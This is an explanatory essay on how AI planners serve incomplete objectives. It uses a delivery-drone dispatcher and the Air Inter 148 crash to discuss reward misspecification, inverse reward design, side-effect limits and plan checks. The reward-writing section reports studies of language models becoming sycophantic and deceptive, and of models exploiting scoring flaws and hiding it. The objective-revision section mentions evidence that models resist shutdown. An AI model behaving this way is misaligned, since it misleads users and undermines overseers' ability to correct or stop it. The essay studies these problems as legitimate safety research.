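In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) ask when an agent can leave out some of a user's concerns and still serve her. A person and a machine perceive the world differently, so the machine cannot simply copy her utility function. Shapiro and Schachter prove that it is nevertheless always possible to create the conditions for trust between the two.

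Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, summarise the central condition, *structural alignment*. The agent must be able to affect the user's utility only through features that its own objective also covers. Let a be the agent's action, x the features in its objective and y everything the user cares about. The condition is then

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x)

In other words, once x is known, the agent's choice of action gives no further information about y. Designers can then set the agent's reward for each x to the utility the user would expect in that situation:

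R(x) = E[U(y) | x]

The average reward from an action now equals the user's expected utility from it, so the agent chooses the action she would prefer. Shapiro and Gervasio call this result *functional alignment*.

If P, Q and R are the only routes available, a planner could serve the dispatcher without any data on people, because the flight time identifies the route and therefore how many people are below. The designer could score a 20-minute flight at −48, a 30-minute flight at −39 and a 40-minute flight at −43, and the planner would choose Q, the 30-minute route. This objective doesn't always treat a shorter flight as better, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply to it.

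The arrangement stops working once flight time no longer determines how many people a route passes over. If a new 30-minute route passes over 1,000 people, the planner will give it the same score as Q. The choice of route then affects residents in a way flight time does not capture, so the structural condition fails. Someone has to add the missing attribute or find a better substitute for it.

Shapiro and Gervasio say that designers can always meet the condition because, in the extreme, x can include everything the agent does and observes. But the user then has to judge what each situation is worth to her, and they concede that this task can become very large without good substitute features. The guarantee is therefore strongest where the agent has few ways to affect what its objective omits.

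They also describe a simulation that shows what can happen to attributes left out of a reward. One car learned to drive among several hundred others on a three-lane motorway. It had the same driving skills each time but a different reward. A "safe driver", penalised only for coming close to a collision, strayed furthest from its target speed. A "goldfish driver", which supposedly had a fishbowl on board, lost points for every manoeuvre but not for following too closely, and it followed the car in front most closely.

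A "reckless driver" earned points for near misses. It still could not run into the car in front, because emergency braking was one of its fixed skills and the reward affected only its choices among permitted actions. Hard constraints like this can limit the damage from a bad objective, but only if someone has anticipated the danger.

### Mistakes in writing rewards

The motorway car learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives points as it acts and learns to collect as many as possible over time. Designers often choose these points by trial and error. A designer who sets them by judging how good each action looks in each situation can overlook that the software maximises the total, and her points may then specify the wrong task. If she adjusts the points until one learning algorithm performs well, they may still work badly with another.

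Points that look sensible separately can add up badly. Suppose the drone earns 100 points for a delivery, and the round trip takes an hour. The designer wants it to keep its battery charged, so she adds 5 points for each minute it spends fully charged at the depot. Waiting now earns 5 points a minute and flying earns about 1.7, so the drone never leaves.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can keep an agent from pursuing the final goal. In its example, the final goal is worth M points, but after reaching it the agent must wait a very long time before it can earn anything again. If the designer also gives M/20 points for being at an intermediate step, the best policy is to stay at that step forever. The objective includes the right goal, so checking it for omissions would not reveal the problem.

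Developers of language models face similar difficulties when they train models to win people's approval. Neth cites Pan and colleagues (2024) and Williams and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this training can make models sycophantic and deceptive, because users reward such answers. Neth also cites Chen and colleagues (2025) on models that exploit flaws in how developers score coding and problem-solving tasks, then hide what they did. These findings show that language models can exploit an incomplete objective set during training, but not how often a model would misuse an incomplete request from a dispatcher.

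### Treating the objective as evidence

A planner does not have to take the stated objective as a full description of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell proposes *inverse reward design*, in which the planner considers several possible true utility functions and works out how probable each is, given the objective the designer wrote and the setting she wrote it for. The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in that setting:

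P(objective | U) ∝ exp(β · U(plan the objective produces there))

Here U is a possible true utility function, and β sets how reliably the designer picks a good objective.

Suppose the dispatcher wrote "minimise flight time" while testing the drone over farmland, where no route passed over anybody. Before receiving this objective, the planner assigned a 50% probability to her caring only about time and 50% to her accepting an extra minute of flight to avoid passing over 32 people. An objective that included people would have produced the same flights over farmland, so leaving them out is not evidence about whether she cares about them. The planner therefore keeps both probabilities at 50% when the drone moves to the town.

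| Route | Cost if only time matters | Cost if people matter too | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
| Q | 30 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| R | 40 | 43.1 | 41.6 |

On average P is still slightly better than Q. A planner that tries to limit the worst case would choose Q, and a planner that can ask has good reason to do so. Hadfield-Menell shows that a system that is uncertain about utility has an incentive to seek supervision.

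If she had written the same objective for the town with these routes in front of her, leaving out the people would be stronger evidence that she doesn't care about them. If β is 0.2 and the only other objective she might have written trades a minute for 32 people, the probability that she cares about people would fall from 50% to 14%. The planner therefore needs information about where she tested her objective. If it wrongly assumes she had the town in mind, it will treat an accidental omission as deliberate.

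A greater weakness is that such a planner, like PGPlanner, can be uncertain only about attributes in its model. In an order-following problem in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a robot whose model lacked some of the properties a person cared about kept risking poor actions, however long it ran. With inverse reward design, the dispatcher doesn't have to mention everything, but the planner's designer still has to list what the dispatcher might care about. A long list makes a cautious planner harder to use, because almost every route will look bad on some attribute that might matter.

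### Limiting side effects

Another approach leaves the objective incomplete and limits how much else the planner may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the objective is an equal gain in the person's utility if the planner keeps every omitted attribute at its current level and the objective equals her utility with those levels fixed. In the two-attribute service, if y stays at 3, the planner can raise x to at most 3.58. Utility then reaches 6.58, just below the maximum of 6.64.

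The planner has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, so researchers have tried to limit changes to the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) to heavily penalise differences between the world and what it would have been without the AI system. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) compared several ways of minimising impact in small simulated worlds.

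For the dispatcher, what counts as a side effect depends largely on the baseline. If the baseline is having no drone, a strict ban on side effects would ground it, since even route R passes over 100 people. If the baseline is last month's service and the drone flew P every day, flying P over 900 people counts as no change.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban, but somebody has to set its size. A general measure of change will also count changes the dispatcher wants, such as the arrival of the blood, or doesn't mind. To balance speed and people properly, the designer would need to give the residents a suitable weight, which the dispatcher left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect limiting impact to remain hard to do robustly. This approach is probably most useful as protection against drastic changes, where the exact size of the penalty matters less.

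### Revising the objective during use

People can also correct an objective after they see what it does. INCA, a scheduling assistant for accidents with hazardous materials, showed its user several candidate schedules and adjusted the weights in its utility function each time the user chose one. According to Shapiro and Gervasio, experiments showed that it could learn different users' preferences this way.

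Adjusting weights works only for attributes already in the function. If a planner scores only flight time and the dispatcher keeps choosing Q over P, it may adjust the weight to favor long flights and offer her L, which takes an hour. To correct the objective, she has to tell the planner that an attribute is missing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who can replace the whole objective or switch the planner off at regular intervals. These powers guarantee nothing if the planner may do anything that raises its objective, because it could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the person can react. She can rule out a loss only by switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the planner is efficient and never sacrifices more of an omitted attribute than it needs to.

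The person then chooses which attributes to include by their *sensitivity*:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is the utility the dispatcher gains from each extra unit of resource spent on attribute i. In the two-attribute example, when x is 4 and y is 2, extra promptness uses four times as much of the resource as the same amount of extra quiet. Quiet is therefore four times as sensitive, so she should make it the objective. Utility will then rise from 6 to its maximum of 6.64, where the two sensitivities are equal and she has to stop the planner. Otherwise, the planner will keep increasing quiet until promptness reaches its floor and utility falls to 4.25.

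Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in the general case, an efficient planner improves the person's utility for some distance if its objective covers the most sensitive attributes. She must update the objective before the planner goes beyond that distance, so the planner must act slowly enough for her to keep up. They also prove that repeated updates lead to the best possible state if each new objective includes the most and least sensitive attributes and the planner holds all the others fixed. Both proofs assume that utility is concave and resource use is convex, which rules out increasing returns.

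Neth objects that the person would have to measure each attribute and know how much it affects her utility. If she could do that, she would have little reason to use an incomplete objective. Neth suggests a less demanding approach, in which the person only has to notice when things are getting worse, stop the planner and write a better objective. This gives up the guarantee of reaching the best state, and it assumes that the planner won't prevent her from switching it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

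Noticing that things are getting worse can be difficult too. Complaints about the drone may arrive weeks after the first flight over the 900 people, and they may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the route, such as roadworks or a new flight path from the airport. The dispatcher could catch this particular omission before take-off by looking at the proposed route on a map.

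## Checking the shared problem before the plan is carried out

On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148 was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board when it began to descend at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate. The Airbus A320 hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, and 87 people died.

The pilots set the autopilot's descent with a single knob that had two modes. In one mode they chose an angle in degrees, and in the other a speed in feet per minute. The same window showed the value for either mode. A descent of 3.3 degrees, the angle the captain had announced for this approach, appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

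The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) did not establish with certainty what had happened. The Commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew wanted 3.3 degrees and believed the autopilot was in angle mode, because they had either forgotten to switch modes or pressed an identical button nearby. It gave the same rating to the alternative that they knew they were in speed mode but entered "33" because it was the number from the briefing. It considered an equipment fault "not very probable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus A320-111*, is firmer than the Commission and calls the mode error "highly probable".

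If either of the more likely explanations is right, the autopilot correctly followed an instruction that the pilots had not meant to give. A dispatcher's planner can also follow an instruction she did not mean to give, but she has time to discover this before take-off.

### Restating the request

The planner can start by restating the request in other words. In an example from *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), a user types "deliver p2 before p0", and the system replies that it will not deliver p0 to one address until it has delivered p2 to another. A user who only meant that p2 should be loaded into the truck first can see the misunderstanding.

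The restatement has to come from the problem definition that the planner will use, as U-Define's restated rules do. If a language model paraphrases the dispatcher's message instead, the paraphrase can be accurate even when the model has translated her request into the wrong problem definition.

Restating the problem catches misread words, but not anything the dispatcher forgot. "The drone will take off by 10:00" would expose the mistaken deadline immediately. But if she asked for the fastest route that avoids the school, an accurate restatement would include only those two requirements. She would agree with it, even though it left out the 900 people under route P. The planner could add that it hasn't considered the number of people below, but only if its designer had thought of them.

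### Showing units and defaults

Letters in the A320's window identified the mode, but the digits were three times as large, and the Commission concluded that pilots could hardly detect the error from the displayed value alone. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission asked for an unambiguous value in the current units. It also asked for the target to appear on the main flight display, where pilots could already check their chosen heading, altitude and speed. According to the FAA, the window later showed "-3300" for the same descent rate.

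The dispatcher could make a similar mistake with her exchange rate. If she enters 32 and the software is set to use people per hour, a minute is worth about half a person and the planner chooses R. Showing "32 people per hour" on the screen would give her a chance to notice the mistake.

She also needs to see the values she never entered, because a restatement of her message would leave them out. The take-off time might default to "now", or the weights might all default to the same value. A temporary ban from last month might still be in force.

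Units and defaults don't help anyone spot a wrong number entered in the right units. If she types 132 instead of 32, the planner chooses P, and "132 people per minute" looks like a plausible preference.

### Looking at a sample plan

A map may reveal a priority that the restatement left out. When the dispatcher sees route P crossing the most crowded part of town, she may realise that she cares how many people the route passes over.

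Allen and Ferguson, in *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, call a concrete proposal of this kind a "straw plan". Their prototype helped users plan the evacuation of a fictional island before a hurricane. It turned the current goals into a schedule and displayed the schedule on maps and charts. Users' reactions to the schedule typically produced further constraints.

A preview can reveal errors only in what it shows. If the map leaves out buildings, P appears only as a line. The A320's screens showed the crew their horizontal position on a map but did not show the descent in a similar way. The Commission thought this difference might have encouraged the crew to concentrate on steering, and it recommended a study of how to display the vertical path as well.

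A sample can also look right by luck. On an ordinary morning, for example, it can look right even though the 10:00 deadline was misread. The dispatcher would learn more from a sample in which loading runs late.

### Changing a priority to see what happens

The planner chooses Q at 32 people per minute, and it would choose Q for any rate between 20 and 60. If the software displays that range, the dispatcher doesn't need to worry about whether she should have said 35.

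*Decision Methods for Adaptive Task-Sharing in Associate Systems* (Paterson and Fehling, 1992) describes a systematic version of this check. The software varies one uncertain quantity at a time, keeps the rest at their usual values, and ranks the quantities by how much each changes the result. Paterson and Fehling suggest that the ranking can also help the user understand the problem and the software's approach to it.

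This check is useful for finding priorities that don't work as the person expects. If the dispatcher moves the time slider from one end to the other and the route never changes, a hard constraint may have removed the alternatives, or the slider may cover too narrow a range.

Varying one thing at a time misses some errors. If two hard constraints each rule out R, relaxing either one alone changes nothing. She also can't vary an attribute that the function leaves out, such as the number of people below.

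### Explaining conflicts between goals

When a request is impossible, the planner should report which parts of it conflict. A negative cycle identifies time limits that conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues built a system that identifies conflicting goals and lets people explore the possible plans in conversation.

The user first lists everything she would like, called the reference goals. She then selects some of them to enforce, and the planner returns a sample plan that satisfies all the enforced goals, if one exists. She looks at what the plan leaves out, asks questions and changes her selection. The system writes goals in temporal logic, so a goal can apply to the whole plan, as "never bring kids shopping" does.

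Its answers depend on two kinds of set:

- A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a set of goals that no plan can satisfy together, although some plan could satisfy them if any one were removed.
- A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals that the user can drop to make the remaining goals achievable, where dropping only part of the set would not be enough.

Suppose the dispatcher wants blood at the clinic, insulin at the care home and the drone back at the depot by 10:30. The battery allows only one delivery, so the blood and insulin goals conflict. The pharmacy will not have the insulin ready until 10:15, too late for a 10:30 return, so the insulin also conflicts with the return. To resolve both conflicts, she must drop at least one goal from each. The two minimal corrections are to drop the insulin or to drop both the blood and the 10:30 return.

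Suppose the current plan delivers the blood and returns on time, and she asks what would happen if she also enforced the insulin. The system takes every conflict that consists of insulin and goals the plan already satisfies, then removes insulin from each. This leaves {blood} and {return}, so she would lose both. If she asks how she could deliver the insulin, the system looks for corrections that keep it and finds {blood, return}. The system has no information about what the goals are worth to her, so it cannot recommend either correction.

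Conventional algorithms calculate the plans and conflicts. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, interprets the questions and words the answers. It also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study struggled to think of any. Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 questions from the main study and found that the model had correctly identified both the type of question and the goals in 91. Most of its failures only led to an extra round of clarification.

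In that study, 131 people recruited online had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon from 19 possible activities, each worth one to three points. The activities produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. One group asked questions in a chat, and the other chose questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates.

| Measure | Chat (66 people) | Fixed questions (65 people) |
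|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Questions per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but the chat group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions, but one chat question could cover several goals, and their questions amounted to about 42 queries per person.

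In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33), but the other group showed no such link. Asking may have helped, or more motivated participants may have both asked more and planned better.

Both groups could ask about conflicts, so the study does not measure the value of explaining them. Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such explanations were more effective than none. They switched off the part of the system that translates new goals and hid the sample plans. Every participant received the same goals with the points already attached, so nobody could forget a goal or misstate how much it mattered. The results apply to searching for a good combination of known goals, which is only part of what the dispatcher has to do.

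Reporting conflicts catches combinations of requirements that cannot all be met, including some caused by typing errors. It misses requests that are achievable but wrong. For example, "the fastest route that avoids the school" may produce no conflict even if the person wanted a different route.

### Keeping the plan recognisable

Allen and Ferguson argue that the new plan after each correction should differ from the old one as little as possible. If the planner calculates a new optimum after every remark, the whole plan may change each time, which confuses and frustrates the user. She would also have to check everything again, including the parts she was happy with.

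To add something to a plan, their prototype tries three methods in order:

1. Keep all the existing steps and fit the new ones around them.
2. Rework only the task that the user is adding to.
3. Replan everything.

Allen and Ferguson report that the first method was enough in the vast majority of cases. Untrained users had a good chance of producing a useful plan, though generally no faster than with another person's help. The paper does not compare the prototype with a planner that starts afresh each time, so the argument for stability is based on experience with one system.

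The paper doesn't measure the loss in plan quality either, but an example shows how large it can be. Suppose a larger drone is due to fly to the clinic and back, 30 minutes each way, and the dispatcher adds a parcel for the care home, which is 20 minutes from the depot and 15 from the clinic. If the planner leaves the first trip unchanged and adds a second, the drone flies for 100 minutes. Adding a stop at the care home on the way back from the clinic would reduce that to 65 minutes without delaying the blood.

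Keeping the current route is sometimes only slightly worse than switching to the best one. If the dispatcher lowers her exchange rate from 32 people per minute to 19, Q becomes equivalent to a 45.8-minute flight over nobody and R to a 45.3-minute one. A planner that always picks the best route would switch from Q to R to gain half a minute, while one that required a gain of at least two minutes would keep Q. At a rate of 10, R would be better by ten minutes and both planners would switch.

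A threshold like this limits the loss to two minutes a flight by the dispatcher's own measure, but the planner has to find the best plan to make the comparison. A planner that stops at the first way of fitting in a new request cannot show her how much worse its plan is than the best one. For the two deliveries, it would be better to show her both the 100-minute plan and the 65-minute one, and to mark how each differs from the plan she approved.

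### When a question is worth asking

Paterson and Fehling have the software decide whether to ask a person a question. It estimates how good the outcome will be with and without the person's answer, then checks whether the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking, including the burden on the person.

Paterson and Fehling's example is a Mars rover that has reached a field of rocks and must decide how far to go around it. People on Earth may judge the size of the rocks from a picture better than the software can, but a signal takes 10 to 45 minutes to go there and back, and somebody has to study the picture. In their calculations, whether it was better to ask people or go ahead depended on the software's existing estimate of the terrain and on how well it and the people could interpret the picture. These results come from a model, and they warn that measuring people's judgement for it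 would take considerable work.

The same calculation works for the drone planner that gave equal odds to the dispatcher caring only about time and to her accepting an extra minute to avoid 32 people. If it doesn't ask her, its best choice is P, with an average penalty of 34.1 minutes. If it asks, it can fly P when only time matters, with a penalty of 20 minutes, and Q otherwise, with a penalty of 39.4. The average falls to 29.7, so her answer is worth 4.4 minutes. If one answer in five is wrong, an answer is worth only 2.5 minutes.

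A question that delays take-off by ten minutes is therefore not worth asking for one flight. But if the answer also applies to the next four mornings, it is worth 22 minutes in total, and the planner should ask.

Questions help only where the planner is uncertain. If it is wrongly certain that "by 10:00" refers to take-off, it will calculate that asking about it has no value. The other checks matter most for these mistakes, because the person can notice them without waiting for a question.

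### Approval without scrutiny

All of this assumes that the dispatcher pays attention to what she approves. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people who used language-model agents as everyday assistants, and found that the agents' plans could be "convincingly wrong". Involving users in planning and execution did not make their trust match the agents' reliability. Users' changes improved flawed plans but could make good ones worse. Requiring people to edit every plan could therefore do harm if most plans are already sound.

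*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), an exploratory study, had people judge plans and rate their trust in the planner. Whether a plan was correct had the strongest influence on both. But when the language model refined its plan, there were signs that trust rose without people becoming better at judging the result. Similarly, Clare and colleagues' most confident operators did not fly measurably better missions. A dispatcher who objects to a route should check its replacement just as carefully, since it comes from the same model.

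Someone can read a plausible plan closely and still miss what is wrong with it, so neither study shows that people approved plans unread. The Air Inter recordings are better evidence about attention. The Commission found that the crew almost completely stopped checking the vertical path once the descent began. With 28 seconds left, the captain used the airbrakes to control the rising speed, apparently without asking why it was rising. The Commission thought the most likely reason was his almost total confidence that the autopilot was doing what he had asked. This is an inference about one flight, whose two pilots had 162 and 61 hours on the A320, though the Commission also describes skipping checks as normal human behaviour under pressure.

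The dispatcher can press a button marked "Approve" without reading anything. The planner could instead ask, "If loading is late, may the drone arrive at 10:30?", which she cannot answer sensibly without thinking about the deadline. Such questions take effort to answer, so the planner should save them for the entries that could change the route or break a hard constraint. Among the other entries, it could highlight those that have changed since the last plan she approved.

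### Changing priorities once work has begun

In the Commission's second explanation of the Air Inter accident, the crew kept using a number from the briefing after the way of flying the descent had changed. To avoid a similar problem, a dispatcher who changes her priorities during a flight should say which earlier instruction the new one replaces.

Allen and Ferguson distinguish between changing a plan and cancelling its goal. If a user says "Don't send the truck to Abyss", the people of Abyss, a town on the island in their example, still need to be evacuated some other way. "Forget about the people at Abyss" removes them from the plan. When a dispatcher says "Don't fly to the clinic", it could mean that the blood should go by van or that nobody needs it any more. Their prototype often failed when users had ordered an action without mentioning its purpose, because it could not work out the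 goal. The dispatcher can avoid this by repeating the goal with the change: "The clinic still needs the blood, but send it by van."

The planner then has to work from the drone's current position. Suppose that ten minutes into route Q, the clinic reports an emergency and the dispatcher raises her rate to 100 people per minute. Before take-off, the planner would have chosen P at that rate. Now the rest of Q would take 20 minutes and pass over another 200 people, while cutting across to P's corridor would take 18 minutes and pass over 700. Switching would save two minutes but take the drone over 500 more people, or 250 per minute saved. This exceeds her rate, so the drone should stay on Q. The planner should notify her of this, or she may assume that her message never arrived.

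She should also say how long the change lasts. If the emergency rate remains in force, tomorrow's routine delivery will take route P over 900 people.

A new prohibition needs an instruction for a drone that is already breaking it. If the police close the airspace over a street market while the drone is there, no plan can satisfy the ban from the moment it takes effect. The dispatcher has to decide whether the drone should leave by the shortest route or land at once, and preferably she writes this rule before the flight.

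The planner should confirm each change by restating the new priority and showing how it affects the rest of the flight. Until it does, the operator should assume that the drone is still following the old instructions.
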